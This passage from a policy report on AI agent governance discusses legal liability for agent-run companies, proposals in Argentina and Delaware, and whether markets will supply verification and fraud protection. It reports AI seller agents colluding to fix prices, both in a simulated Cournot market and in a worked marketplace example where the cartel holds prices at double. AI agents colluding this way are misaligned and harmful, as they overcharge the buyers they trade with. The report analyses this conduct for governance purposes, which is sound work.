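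Some governments are considering whether agents should be able to sue and be sued. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues see some benefits, since a business might be more willing to deal with an agent it could take to court. They also warn that owners could use such companies to escape blame, and they doubt that the change is necessary, because courts can already hold people and corporations responsible. If an agent's company had no money, a victim could win in court and still receive nothing, unless the law required insurance.

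No one has measured how liability affects companies that deploy agents. The closest evidence comes from the simulated Cournot market, where automatic penalties sharply reduced collusion. Those penalties were immediate and certain, whereas a court case can take years.

### What markets will and won't supply

Companies may well build much of this without philanthropy. Businesses lose money to fraud, so they have reason to pay for protection against it. Google and its partners produced signed agent cards and payment mandates, and Visa built its directory of verified agents, before the joint call closed. A bank that must refund a customer after an agent's mistake will also want good records of what the customer approved.

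The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners accept part of this argument. They expect markets to solve some of the problems but not others, and one of their criteria for grants is whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely. Markets will probably work least well where the company that could act does not bear the loss. On the open internet, which Reid and colleagues put in their tier without a central authority, there may be no company that could act.

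Suppose, for example, that a marketplace hosts the four colluding sellers and charges a 5% fee. When they hold the price at 20, buyers spend 2,000 a round and the marketplace earns 100. If it broke up the cartel and the price fell to 10, it would earn only 50.

A rival marketplace with lower prices could attract buyers and give the first marketplace a reason to act, but only if buyers can tell that they are paying too much. In Anthropic's trial, people rated their deals as equally fair whether a strong or a weak model had represented them.
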